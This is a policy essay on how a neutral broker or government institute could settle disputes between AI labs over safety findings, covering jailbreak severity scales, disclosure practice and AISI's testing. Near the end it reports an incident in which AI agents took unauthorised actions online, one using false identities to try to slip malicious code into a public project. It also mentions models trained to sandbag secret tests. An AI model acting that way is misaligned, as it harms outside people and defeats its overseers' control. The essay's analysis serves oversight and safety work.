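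AI research may be easier to repeat in one respect, because a lab can save an AI system's instructions, code and intermediate steps, while a human scientist cannot recall every decision behind an experiment. The broker could restart the system from the same instructions and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. To allow this, lab A would have to keep the exact model that did the research, even after replacing it with a newer one.

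Reviewers will also want help from AI, and the terms should specify which company's models they use. METR used its free allowance from Anthropic mostly for data analysis, so Claude presumably helped it examine Anthropic. Anthropic's risk report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A model may notice mistakes that people miss, but it may share the blind spots of the company that trained it.

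In a two-lab review, a broker that used lab A's model through lab A's servers would also send lab A the private questions from lab B, and using lab B's model would send lab B the training records from lab A. The safest choice is probably to run an open model, whose weights anyone can download, on the broker's own computers. That model might be weaker than either lab's best, so human reviewers should check a random sample of its work.

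### A term sheet for lab A and lab B

Labs A and B could put all of this into a short agreement. The numbers below are invented, like the rest of the example:

| Term | What the labs agree |
|---|---|
| Questions | Does the method make lab A's model less deceptive? Did lab A's original evidence show that it does? |
| Access | The broker sees both versions of the model, the relevant training records, a log of every version of the method that lab A tried, and lab B's tests |
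| Interviews | The broker may speak privately to anyone who worked on the method or the tests |
| Tests | Lab A's original test and lab B's private tests, with 4,000 trials per version on each |
| AI assistance | An open model on the broker's computers |
| Reviewers | Nobody with shares, a recent job, paid work or a pending job offer at either lab |
| Payment | Each lab pays half in advance |
| Comments | Both labs get the same draft and ten working days to report errors |
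| Redactions | Only trade secrets, personal data and dangerous details; the broker says whether they affected its conclusion |
| Release | Both labs receive the final report at the same time |
| Withdrawal | Once testing starts, the broker will disclose that a lab withdrew |
| Use of the method | If lies fall by at least a quarter on both sets of tests, lab A describes the method to lab B |

The last term gives both labs a reason to care about small differences. On lab A's original test, lies fell from 12 per 100 answers to 3, a drop of three-quarters. On lab B's tests, they fell from 12 to 10, a drop of a sixth. If the larger test runs produce the same rates, lab A may keep its method to itself, and lab B will lose its chance to learn how the method works. Lab B would then have a reason to argue that its own tests were too strict. Lab A wanted credit for a method that works, but it may be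 content not to dispute the result.

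## How disputes over a safety finding can be settled

After a broker reports its results, at least one of the labs may reject them. A single dispute over a safety finding often involves several disagreements, each of which needs different evidence to settle.

Suppose an engineer at lab B gets lab A's public model to write working attack code, and lab B reports the jailbreak. Lab A could dispute four things:

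| Dispute | Lab A's objection | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the finding real? | The model refused when lab A tried the prompt | A rerun on the same version of the model |
| How severe is it? | Free tools can already write this code | A comparison with those tools, scored on an agreed scale |
| How soon must lab A fix it? | A proper fix means three months of retraining | Evidence of real attacks, and a test of quicker fixes |
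| What may lab B publish? | The report would teach people the attack | A check of what each passage would give an attacker |

It makes sense to confirm that a finding is real before arguing about anything else. The broker can try the jailbreak itself, but one failed attempt proves little, because models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. If a jailbreak works one time in ten on average, a broker has about a 35% chance of never seeing it work in ten tries, and about a 4% chance in thirty. Lab A may also have changed its filters since lab B's report, so the broker needs the version that lab B used.

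The labs also have to agree on what the model should have refused. In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of what Claude Fable 5's filters are meant to block. The filters should always block requests for ransomware and other malware. Until Anthropic can better verify who is asking, they should also block work that security professionals do legitimately but attackers could exploit, such as breaking into a network to test it. Anthropic allows many less risky requests, including those to find flaws that other models can already find, but blocks a large share of them as a safety margin. It does not intend to block ordinary defensive work, such as fixing known bugs.

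Someone who gets Fable to write ransomware has clearly found a failure, but if they only got it to find an easy bug, the labs would mostly argue about severity.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic published the list with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July, in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, that the scale was meant to help companies and governments discuss jailbreak risks. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

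An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find its level. The table draws on the July draft and on an earlier summary by Anthropic, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* quotes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
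| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the method into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the method? | It took specialists months to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

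Capability gain concerns hacking expertise, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting AI models. A jailbreak can therefore be trivial to use but give attackers little they could not get elsewhere. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs expertise to identify those three, which lowers the capability gain score.

Two rules limit the assessor's discretion. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, the summed score sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise. Reasons to raise it include an especially dangerous answer, a flaw with no quick fix, and a flaw that combines with other unfixed flaws to make them all worse.

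The minimum stops a lab from accepting all four scores and then arguing that the total is too harsh. It also gives the lab a strong reason to dispute the capability gain score, because a zero there ends the assessment. Anthropic's argument in the Fable 5 dispute, that other models could find the same flaws, amounts to arguing for a capability gain score near zero. An assessor who gave a zero would not have gone on to score breadth, the criterion that covers the officials' worry about other uses of the method.

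### Why the grade for Log4Shell falls over time

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that many programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on vulnerable servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model at different times to find the flaw.

If we assume that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021, the capability gain is high. If the jailbreak works only on that flaw, it scores zero for breadth. The assessor could still raise the final level, because the draft allows this for a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software even when the method is narrow.

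Today the same jailbreak would get the same answer from the model, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

Grading a jailbreak against the public tools available at the time of grading seems right as a measure of danger, but it rewards delay. If a lab spends three months disputing a report, the jailbreak may get a lower severity grade simply because public tools have improved. A broker could prevent this by comparing the jailbreak with the tools available on the day of the report.

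The grade also depends on how well other labs protect their models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* showed that some leading models are cheap to jailbreak. If such a model counts as an existing tool, one lab's weak safeguards lower the grade of jailbreaks on every other lab's models. Otherwise, a jailbreak can get a high grade even though attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere. Either reading is defensible, so somebody has to choose one before scoring starts.

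### What the Forum's version changed

The Forum's rating system for cyber jailbreaks followed in November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's assessors score essentially the same four things as in Anthropic's draft, so the most important change is probably the wider support. Anthropic wrote its draft with a few partners, whereas most of the Forum's member firms have publicly backed the Forum's version. A lab will find it harder to reject criteria it has endorsed when a rival applies them to the lab's own model.

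Experience with software suggests that assessors may reach different ratings even when they share criteria. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored common types of flaw inconsistently. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again later, 68% changed their severity ratings. These users had no reason to favour a particular score, but a lab rating a jailbreak of its own model does. If the lab scores each of the four axes one point lower than a rival would, its total is four points lower, which may well change the level.

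Both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks, so they would not help two labs grade a biology jailbreak or a model that deceives its users. AIVSS, a broader scoring system from the software security non-profit OWASP, also covers misaligned agents and poisoned training data, but it was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026.

Resilient Cyber argues that OWASP or a similar body should maintain the jailbreak scale too, because people will doubt a scale that belongs to the companies it grades. The newsletter's author helped found AIVSS and so has a stake in the matter, but the objection is reasonable and applies to the Forum as much as to Anthropic. Moving the scale to OWASP would only partly answer it, because AIVSS's founding members include people from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic as well as from government agencies, banks and universities.

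### Why a scale needs someone to apply it

Anthropic's draft allows a higher grade "where it is judged that the rubric underestimates real-world risk", but doesn't specify who makes that judgment. Suppose lab A rates a jailbreak CJS-1 and lab B rates it CJS-3. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, lab B's rating is nine times as serious as lab A's. If neither lab has to accept the other's score, lab A will probably act on its own.

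Labs already contest the severity of outside researchers' findings and set their own deadlines, according to FAR.AI. Gleave and his co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, add that labs often grade reports against criteria the researcher cannot see, and that a finding one lab puts in its top category may barely interest another. Labs also have a reason to grade successful attacks as minor, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside attacks.

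Sometimes a dispute never starts because the lab doesn't engage with the finding. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but SpaceXAI's bug bounty programme had directed people to that address.

According to WIRED, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind responded to an outside report on safeguards, apparently FAR.AI's, by saying that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. They do differ, but FAR.AI had tested for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which are serious subjects. No neutral body had graded the individual answers, so readers had to choose between the tester's account and the company's.

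Disputes also arise over deadlines. Google has said that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both could be right, since a lab might add a filter within days but spend months retraining the model.

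Whoever settles the dispute would have to say what counts as a fix. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt, so a realistic deadline has to require a measurable reduction in successful attacks. Even a high block rate may not be enough. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the lab closes an account after three blocked attempts, the chance per account falls to about 3%.

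Severity alone is also a poor guide to how urgent a fix is. For years, US federal agencies set deadlines for fixing software largely by CVSS score. The government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach with one that gives more weight to circumstances, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether they can automate the attack. The same jailbreak is much more urgent to fix in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a chatbot that answers delivery questions.

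### Who decides when software has a flaw

Software security has relied on third parties for decades. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, helps them coordinate their fixes and publishes an advisory.

By default, CERT/CC publishes an advisory on a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if the companies have no fix. It makes the final decision on timing and can change the date in unusual circumstances, such as when attackers are already using the flaw. A company can add its own statement to the advisory, including a denial that its product has the flaw, but cannot veto publication.

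CERT/CC influences companies by controlling when a flaw is published, since it cannot order them to fix it. This would work less well for some jailbreaks. When a software flaw is published, users can switch the program off or block the attack. Publishing a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon would mostly endanger the public, because people have no similar way to protect themselves from a stranger who uses it.

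A broker could instead publish the name of the lab, the severity of the jailbreak, and the number of days it has gone unfixed. This would pressure the lab without telling attackers how to reproduce the jailbreak. The deadline could often be shorter than 45 days, because a lab can update its filters for all its customers at once, while a software company usually has to wait for its customers to install a patch.

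When a jailbreak works on several labs' models, the first lab to announce a fix shows attackers where to look while the other labs are still exposed. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association that also maintains CVSS, has guidelines for software flaws that affect several companies. It encourages the companies to share information during an embargo, coordinate their announcements and prepare for leaks. It also recommends an outside coordinator when they need help working together.

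Even a well-organised embargo can fail. Chipmakers and software companies kept the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown secret for about seven months, but journalists worked out much of the story in January 2018, about a week before the planned announcement. Labs could find an embargo easier to keep, because outsiders can study a software patch to learn what it repairs but cannot easily study a filter on a lab's servers.

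The CVE Program, which assigns identification numbers to publicly known software flaws, can mark an entry as "disputed" when there is an unresolved disagreement about whether the flaw exists. A broker could similarly publish its ruling with a note that lab A rejects it. Lab B would at least know about the objection and could judge it for itself.

### Proposals for a disclosure centre for AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) draws on software security to propose a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a disclosure centre to pass each report to everyone it affects. The form would help establish whether a finding is real, because it asks for details such as which system the researcher tested and how to reproduce the flaw. The centre would mainly coordinate reports, so labs could still disagree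 about how severe a flaw is.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want a clearinghouse with more authority. It would grade every jailbreak on one scale, with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, researchers could publish their work, and the clearinghouse would report how long each lab took to fix its models. The labs would help write the scale and pay researchers' rewards, so the clearinghouse would still need protection from a lab that threatened to withdraw its funding.

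Until such a body exists, they suggest that a researcher should be able to appeal a lab's grade to an independent expert. The lab could override the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include the override in published statistics. If lab A rejected the expert's grade in 12 of 15 appeals, for example, other labs would know not to rely too heavily on lab A's own grades.

FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, may be a first piece of this system. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released it in July 2026. Gleave and Barton-Cooper note that the tool is at an early stage and that labs can choose not to engage with it.

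The proposals would also change what researchers may publish. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants need permission to publish even after a lab has fixed the problem. It is unclear whether they may warn another lab whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is less restrictive. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, they can publish once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies immediately. A broker should start from those terms so that a neutral reviewer hired by two labs can warn both about a shared flaw.

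### Binding expert determination

CERT/CC decides when to publish, but labs A and B also need someone to decide what a test result means. Companies often solve this problem through expert determination, in which their contract names an independent specialist to answer a technical question and binds both sides to the answer. For example, buyers and sellers of businesses use it when they disagree about accounts.

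An expert can investigate directly and usually works faster than a court, and the expert's answer is hard to overturn. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, the English Court of Appeal held that an accountant's determination was binding because the accountant had answered the question in the contract. The court would not reopen it merely because one side thought it was wrong.

The expert has to follow the contract closely. *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001) concerned a cargo of fuel whose density an inspector had to measure by a specified method. The inspector used a newer and more accurate method, and the Court of Appeal held that the result did not bind the parties. If a broker improved a deception test halfway through a review, its finding could fail to bind the labs for the same reason.

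If one lab ignores an expert's decision, the other generally has to sue for breach of contract. Arbitration is slower and more formal, but courts in most countries will enforce an arbitrator's award under an international treaty. Labs in different countries might therefore want an expert for questions about test results and an arbitrator for disputes over refusals to comply.

For a dispute about severity, the labs could also borrow a rule from American baseball, where arbitrators in salary disputes must choose either the player's figure or the team's. If lab A proposed CJS-1 and lab B proposed CJS-3, the expert would have to choose one or the other. This would give each lab a reason to propose a grade the expert might accept. But the expert could not choose CJS-2 even if it was clearly correct, so the rule suits small disputes better than dangerous ones.

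### Labs A and B go through the procedure

In the hypothetical review of lab A's method for reducing deception, the broker runs each set of tests 4,000 times on each version of the model. On lab B's tests, it counts 480 lies without the method and 400 with it, a fall of about 17%. The fall is much larger on lab A's own tests. The review's terms require lab A to describe its method to lab B only if lies fall by at least a quarter on both sets of tests.

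Lab A is happy to keep its method secret, so lab B objects instead. Lab B argues, as lab A did earlier, that the graders counted honest mistakes as lies.

| Step | What happens | Where a broker without sanctions gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Lab B asks for a regrade within ten working days and explains which grading rule caused the problem | Lab B can keep filing weak claims to delay the result |
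| Reply | Lab A answers within ten working days that the graders followed lab B's own rules | Lab A can stay silent |
| Rerun | Two new graders reread the 880 disputed answers and a sample of the rest, without knowing which version wrote them | Lab A can withhold its key to the encrypted answers |
| Ruling | The broker decides whether the corrected result meets the target | Lab A can ignore the ruling |
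| Appeal | An outside expert, whom the labs chose before testing began, checks whether the broker followed the terms | Lab A can refuse to cooperate |
| Publication | Both labs receive the final ruling at once, and the public gets a summary with any objections | Lab A can give lab B a description too vague to use |

The new graders count a false answer as a lie only if the model's reasoning or its other answers show that it knew the truth. They find 200 honest mistakes among each version's false answers. Removing these leaves 280 lies without the method and 200 with it, a fall of about 29%. The method still prevents 80 lies, but these are now a larger share of the total, so the result passes the target.

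Lab A appeals on two grounds. The first is that the measured fall of 29% is uncertain, which is true, as the 95% range is about 15% to 40%. But the terms refer to the fall in lies and don't require near-certainty, so the expert would probably accept the measured figure. If the terms had required the whole range to lie above a quarter, the measured fall would have had to be at least about 38%.

Its other argument is more serious. The labs agreed to use lab B's tests, but the broker replaced one of the grading rules after seeing the result. This resembles the inspector's mistake in the fuel case. The broker can answer that the labs asked whether the method reduced deception, and honest mistakes are not deception. An expert could reasonably decide either way, so the terms should specify in advance whether the broker may correct a grading rule that doesn't fit the question.

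The labs can also prevent most of the deadlocks in the table before testing starts. A lab that loses a claim could pay for the regrade, which would discourage weak claims. The contract could let the broker rule without a reply if lab A misses its deadline. Each lab could leave a copy of its key with a third party, so neither could block a regrade. Lab A could also deposit a sealed description of its method at the start, and the reviewers who read its training records could check that the description is complete. The broker would open the description only if lab B won.

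These arrangements work because lab A hands over the material while it still hopes to win. They are less useful for a jailbreak, since lab A cannot deposit a fix for a flaw nobody has found yet. If the broker orders lab A to repair its model within fourteen days and lab A refuses, the broker can publish the missed deadline, exclude lab A from future reviews or keep a cash deposit. Suppose the deposit is $10 million and the only quick fix is to take the model offline, which would cost lab A $2 million a day. If the permanent repair takes more than five days, lab A saves money by forfeiting the deposit and leaving the flawed model on sale.

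## Government safety institutes as brokers

A government can order a lab to take its model off the market, which is a stronger penalty than a private broker keeping the lab's deposit. Two government bodies already do part of a broker's job by testing unreleased models from several rival labs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its US counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

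### What the labs give them

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release and do research with the companies. Labs often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives these details but does not mention training data or records of how a lab built its model. A reviewer would need both to check lab A's method for reducing deception.

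Labs have trusted CAISI with very sensitive models. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), when Anthropic was holding back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, CAISI was among the few US agencies with access, while the government's cybersecurity agency had none.

AISI has similar voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers let it switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI has also attacked the internal monitors that AI companies use. This is closer to cross-lab safety review than a capability test is, because it checks whether a company's protection works.

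The two bodies differ most in funding. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AISI already had more than 30 researchers in May 2024. The AP calls CAISI "tiny" but doesn't say how many staff it has.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Labs with announced arrangements | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | The same four and xAI |
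| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Publication | Regular reports that name the models | Had stopped by August 2026 |
| Head | Henry de Zoete, chief executive | An acting director, who also runs NIST |

### Whether anything passes between labs

Neither body appears to pass one lab's confidential material to another. NIST says CAISI's agreements support "information-sharing", but the recipients it describes are government experts. In 2024, AISI and its US counterpart agreed to share access to models, and they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Governments can therefore share material with each other without it reaching a rival lab.

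Lessons from testing one lab's model can still help another lab. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic model attempted an unauthorised attack on outside software during one of AISI's tests. In September, AISI published results from simulations testing for the same kind of behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which showed it more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI learned something useful about its own model without seeing Anthropic's.

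Neither body is publicly known to have ruled on a dispute between two labs, including the one between Amazon and Anthropic over Fable 5.

AISI's comparisons of named models come closest to a ruling. It ran models from Anthropic and OpenAI on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI judged its hacking ability to be similar to Mythos Preview's.

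Anthropic and US officials lacked this sort of evidence in June, when they disagreed about whether GPT-5.5 could do what Fable 5 had done. AISI's evidence would not have settled the argument, because AISI had tested an older Anthropic model. But a neutral body that already had both labs' models could have run Amazon's prompts on each within days.

### The test on AISI's hardest network

AISI's latest test, Zero Energy, gives a better idea of what common testing can and cannot show. It is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack safely, and it imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The models began with a network connection but no password, and had to gain control of the company's research computers. Unlike earlier ranges,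 this one contained no deliberate weakness.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, report the results:

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
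| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The newer Astra model was clearly faster and cheaper. The runs cannot show which model is more reliable, because a model that succeeds only 78% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

All three models come from OpenAI, so this is not yet a comparison between labs. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI promises to test other labs' models. Making those tests fair will be difficult. A mistake in the network's router gave OpenAI's models a better starting position than AISI had intended, one Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. Correcting these faults will make the test harder for the next lab's model, but leaving them in will make it a poorer guide to real networks. AISI's technical report may also be in newer models' training data.

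AISI measured the models' abilities with OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The network had automated protection but no human defenders. A rival could learn from the results how well GPT-6.2 Astra hacks, but not how hard it is for a customer to make it hack.

The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", its label for the most dangerous level of hacking ability. This is a real check on a lab's safety claim, but agreement was easy because OpenAI had already given its models the worst rating. AISI would be in a harder position if its tests contradicted a lab that had called its model safe.

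As Constantin reported, AISI spent four days in mid-November testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. AISI published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. It acknowledged the test's weaknesses, but does not appear to have said what it left out of the public report or whether OpenAI could ask for removals. A broker should publish both, as METR did when it listed the evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

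De Zoete wrote that AISI had expected the network to last "a lot longer". A broker would have to keep building new tests, and few private organisations could spend five months on a test that the first suitable model solves.

### What a government tester adds

Governments have knowledge that a private broker may lack. To judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct, a tester needs to know the correct answer, which is often classified. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. The National Cyber Security Centre brought knowledge of real attackers to the design of Zero Energy.

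A safety institute also sells no AI models, which makes its warnings easier to believe, especially alarming ones. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, after several labs reported that their models had misbehaved during tests, some commentators wondered whether the companies were showing off how powerful their products were. AISI had no such motive when it reported similar behaviour.

A government can still have a stake in the result. The US government uses the models that CAISI tests, and OpenAI was marketing a rival cybersecurity model to officials while those officials negotiated over access to Mythos Preview. The government has also quarreled with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. In a review between OpenAI and Anthropic, either company might therefore suspect that officials preferred the more accommodating supplier.

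Legal powers are the remaining advantage, but they belong more to the governments than to the institutes. AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements, so a lab can decline to hand over its training records. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a US House committee advanced a bill in June to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. Until it does, the government can reorganise CAISI at any time.

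### Political direction and a small budget

The Trump administration has already changed CAISI a good deal. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head.

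Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, and either would be a problem for a broker, because a lab that disliked a finding could try to appeal to the White House.

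Responsibility for AI has also shifted elsewhere in the government. In October, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took charge of a White House task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Some foreign labs would probably hesitate to share secrets with a testing body so close to an intelligence chief.

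CAISI's failure to keep publishing may do more harm than the changes of leadership. In July, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed US models in hacking. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its safety reports. If a broker publishes nothing, neither rival can show the public that it passed, and outsiders cannot tell whether the broker treats companies alike.

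CAISI's budget comes to $2 million for each of the five companies it has agreements with, and that has to cover staff, secure computers, test design and any testing of Chinese models. Even OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. AISI has far more resources, but checking a training method takes longer than running a set of tests on a finished model, and AISI would have to fit the work around its duties to the British government.

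### The White House's unpublished framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system for testing the hacking abilities of new models. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give government testers access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the order also requires protection for the labs' secrets and rules out compulsory licensing.

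The order put officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of designing the tests and the framework, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. CAISI's parent department is not one of the three, although NIST had called CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing a month earlier, so a lab looking for a government broker might not know which office to approach.

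Officials finished the framework on time at the start of August but did not publish it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Next Web reported that the tests and thresholds are classified, although the framework itself is not. Forlini wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that only companies that might take part would see the details.

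Classifying the tests makes sense because a lab that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid the "covered" label. Secrecy about procedure is harder to defend. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs objected and that critics warned Washington might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start". If lab A has commented on the draft and lab B has never seen it, lab B cannot tell whether the government is holding its model to the same standard as lab A's, so it has little reason to trust a ruling in lab A's favour.

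The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under public-records law. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

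The case is mildly reassuring for labs worried about public-records requests, because the government fought hard to keep its own papers secret. But it was protecting its own policy, and a future administration might not fight as hard to protect a company's test results.

### When a finding could become an order

A lab that gives CAISI a model has to consider what the rest of the government might do with the results. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also issued the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline. Evaluators from across the government can take part in CAISI's tests and discuss them in a joint task force, so the findings reach other agencies.

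US pilots report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator so that the body receiving the reports cannot suspend their licences. AISI is somewhat closer to that model because it sits in a research and technology department and Britain has no general licensing system for AI models. Its agreement with its US counterpart weakens the separation between reporting and enforcement, since a lab might fear that US officials would soon learn of any problem AISI found.

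If labs A and B wanted AISI to review lab A's method, they could ask for a written rule about who in government may see the results. AISI might promise to keep routine findings within the review team and pass on only evidence of serious and immediate danger. For example, the team would report a working method for making a biological weapon, but not the number of deceptive answers a model gave in 4,000 trials. The labs would also need to let AISI send lab A's results to lab B, and to agree on an outside expert to hear appeals.

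The rule could not be absolute, because ministers are unlikely to let their own staff withhold knowledge of a grave danger from them, and the public would probably agree with the ministers. Labs that want a stronger guarantee would have to use a private broker and lose access to classified knowledge.

### The UK institute's own incident

A government broker can also cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. AI agents had been acting on the open internet without permission, and some of their actions targeted real people and organisations.

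AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to persuade a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, and has found no evidence of lasting harm.

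AISI had intentionally given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, to test the models at their most capable. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to conclude it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour.

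General security monitoring caught the problem, since AISI was not monitoring the test itself live. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had been too slow to reconsider as the models improved. It has since tightened network controls and promised live monitoring and better checks that each task is solvable.

By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during safety tests. In October, US agencies issued voluntary guidance that covered how to secure test environments and recommended independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). A broker would risk such break-ins more often than any one lab, because it would test several labs' models with their protections removed.

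The incident also shows how easily a broker could treat a lab unfairly. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, although AISI had run them a similar number of times (43 and 35). These totals are a poor basis for comparing the two companies because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, which left instructions that later agents found and used. A broker would have to isolate each run from the others before counting actions.

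Responsibility is also hard to assign, because Anthropic trained the model and AISI designed the test, so each could blame the other. AISI said it was working with Anthropic and OpenAI to investigate, and planned an independent review by METR. A broker's contract should require such a review from the start and specify who warns the victims and who pays for any damage.

### Working across borders

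Two labs from different countries may not want either lab's government as the broker. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national institutes, could be an alternative. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good practice for testing.

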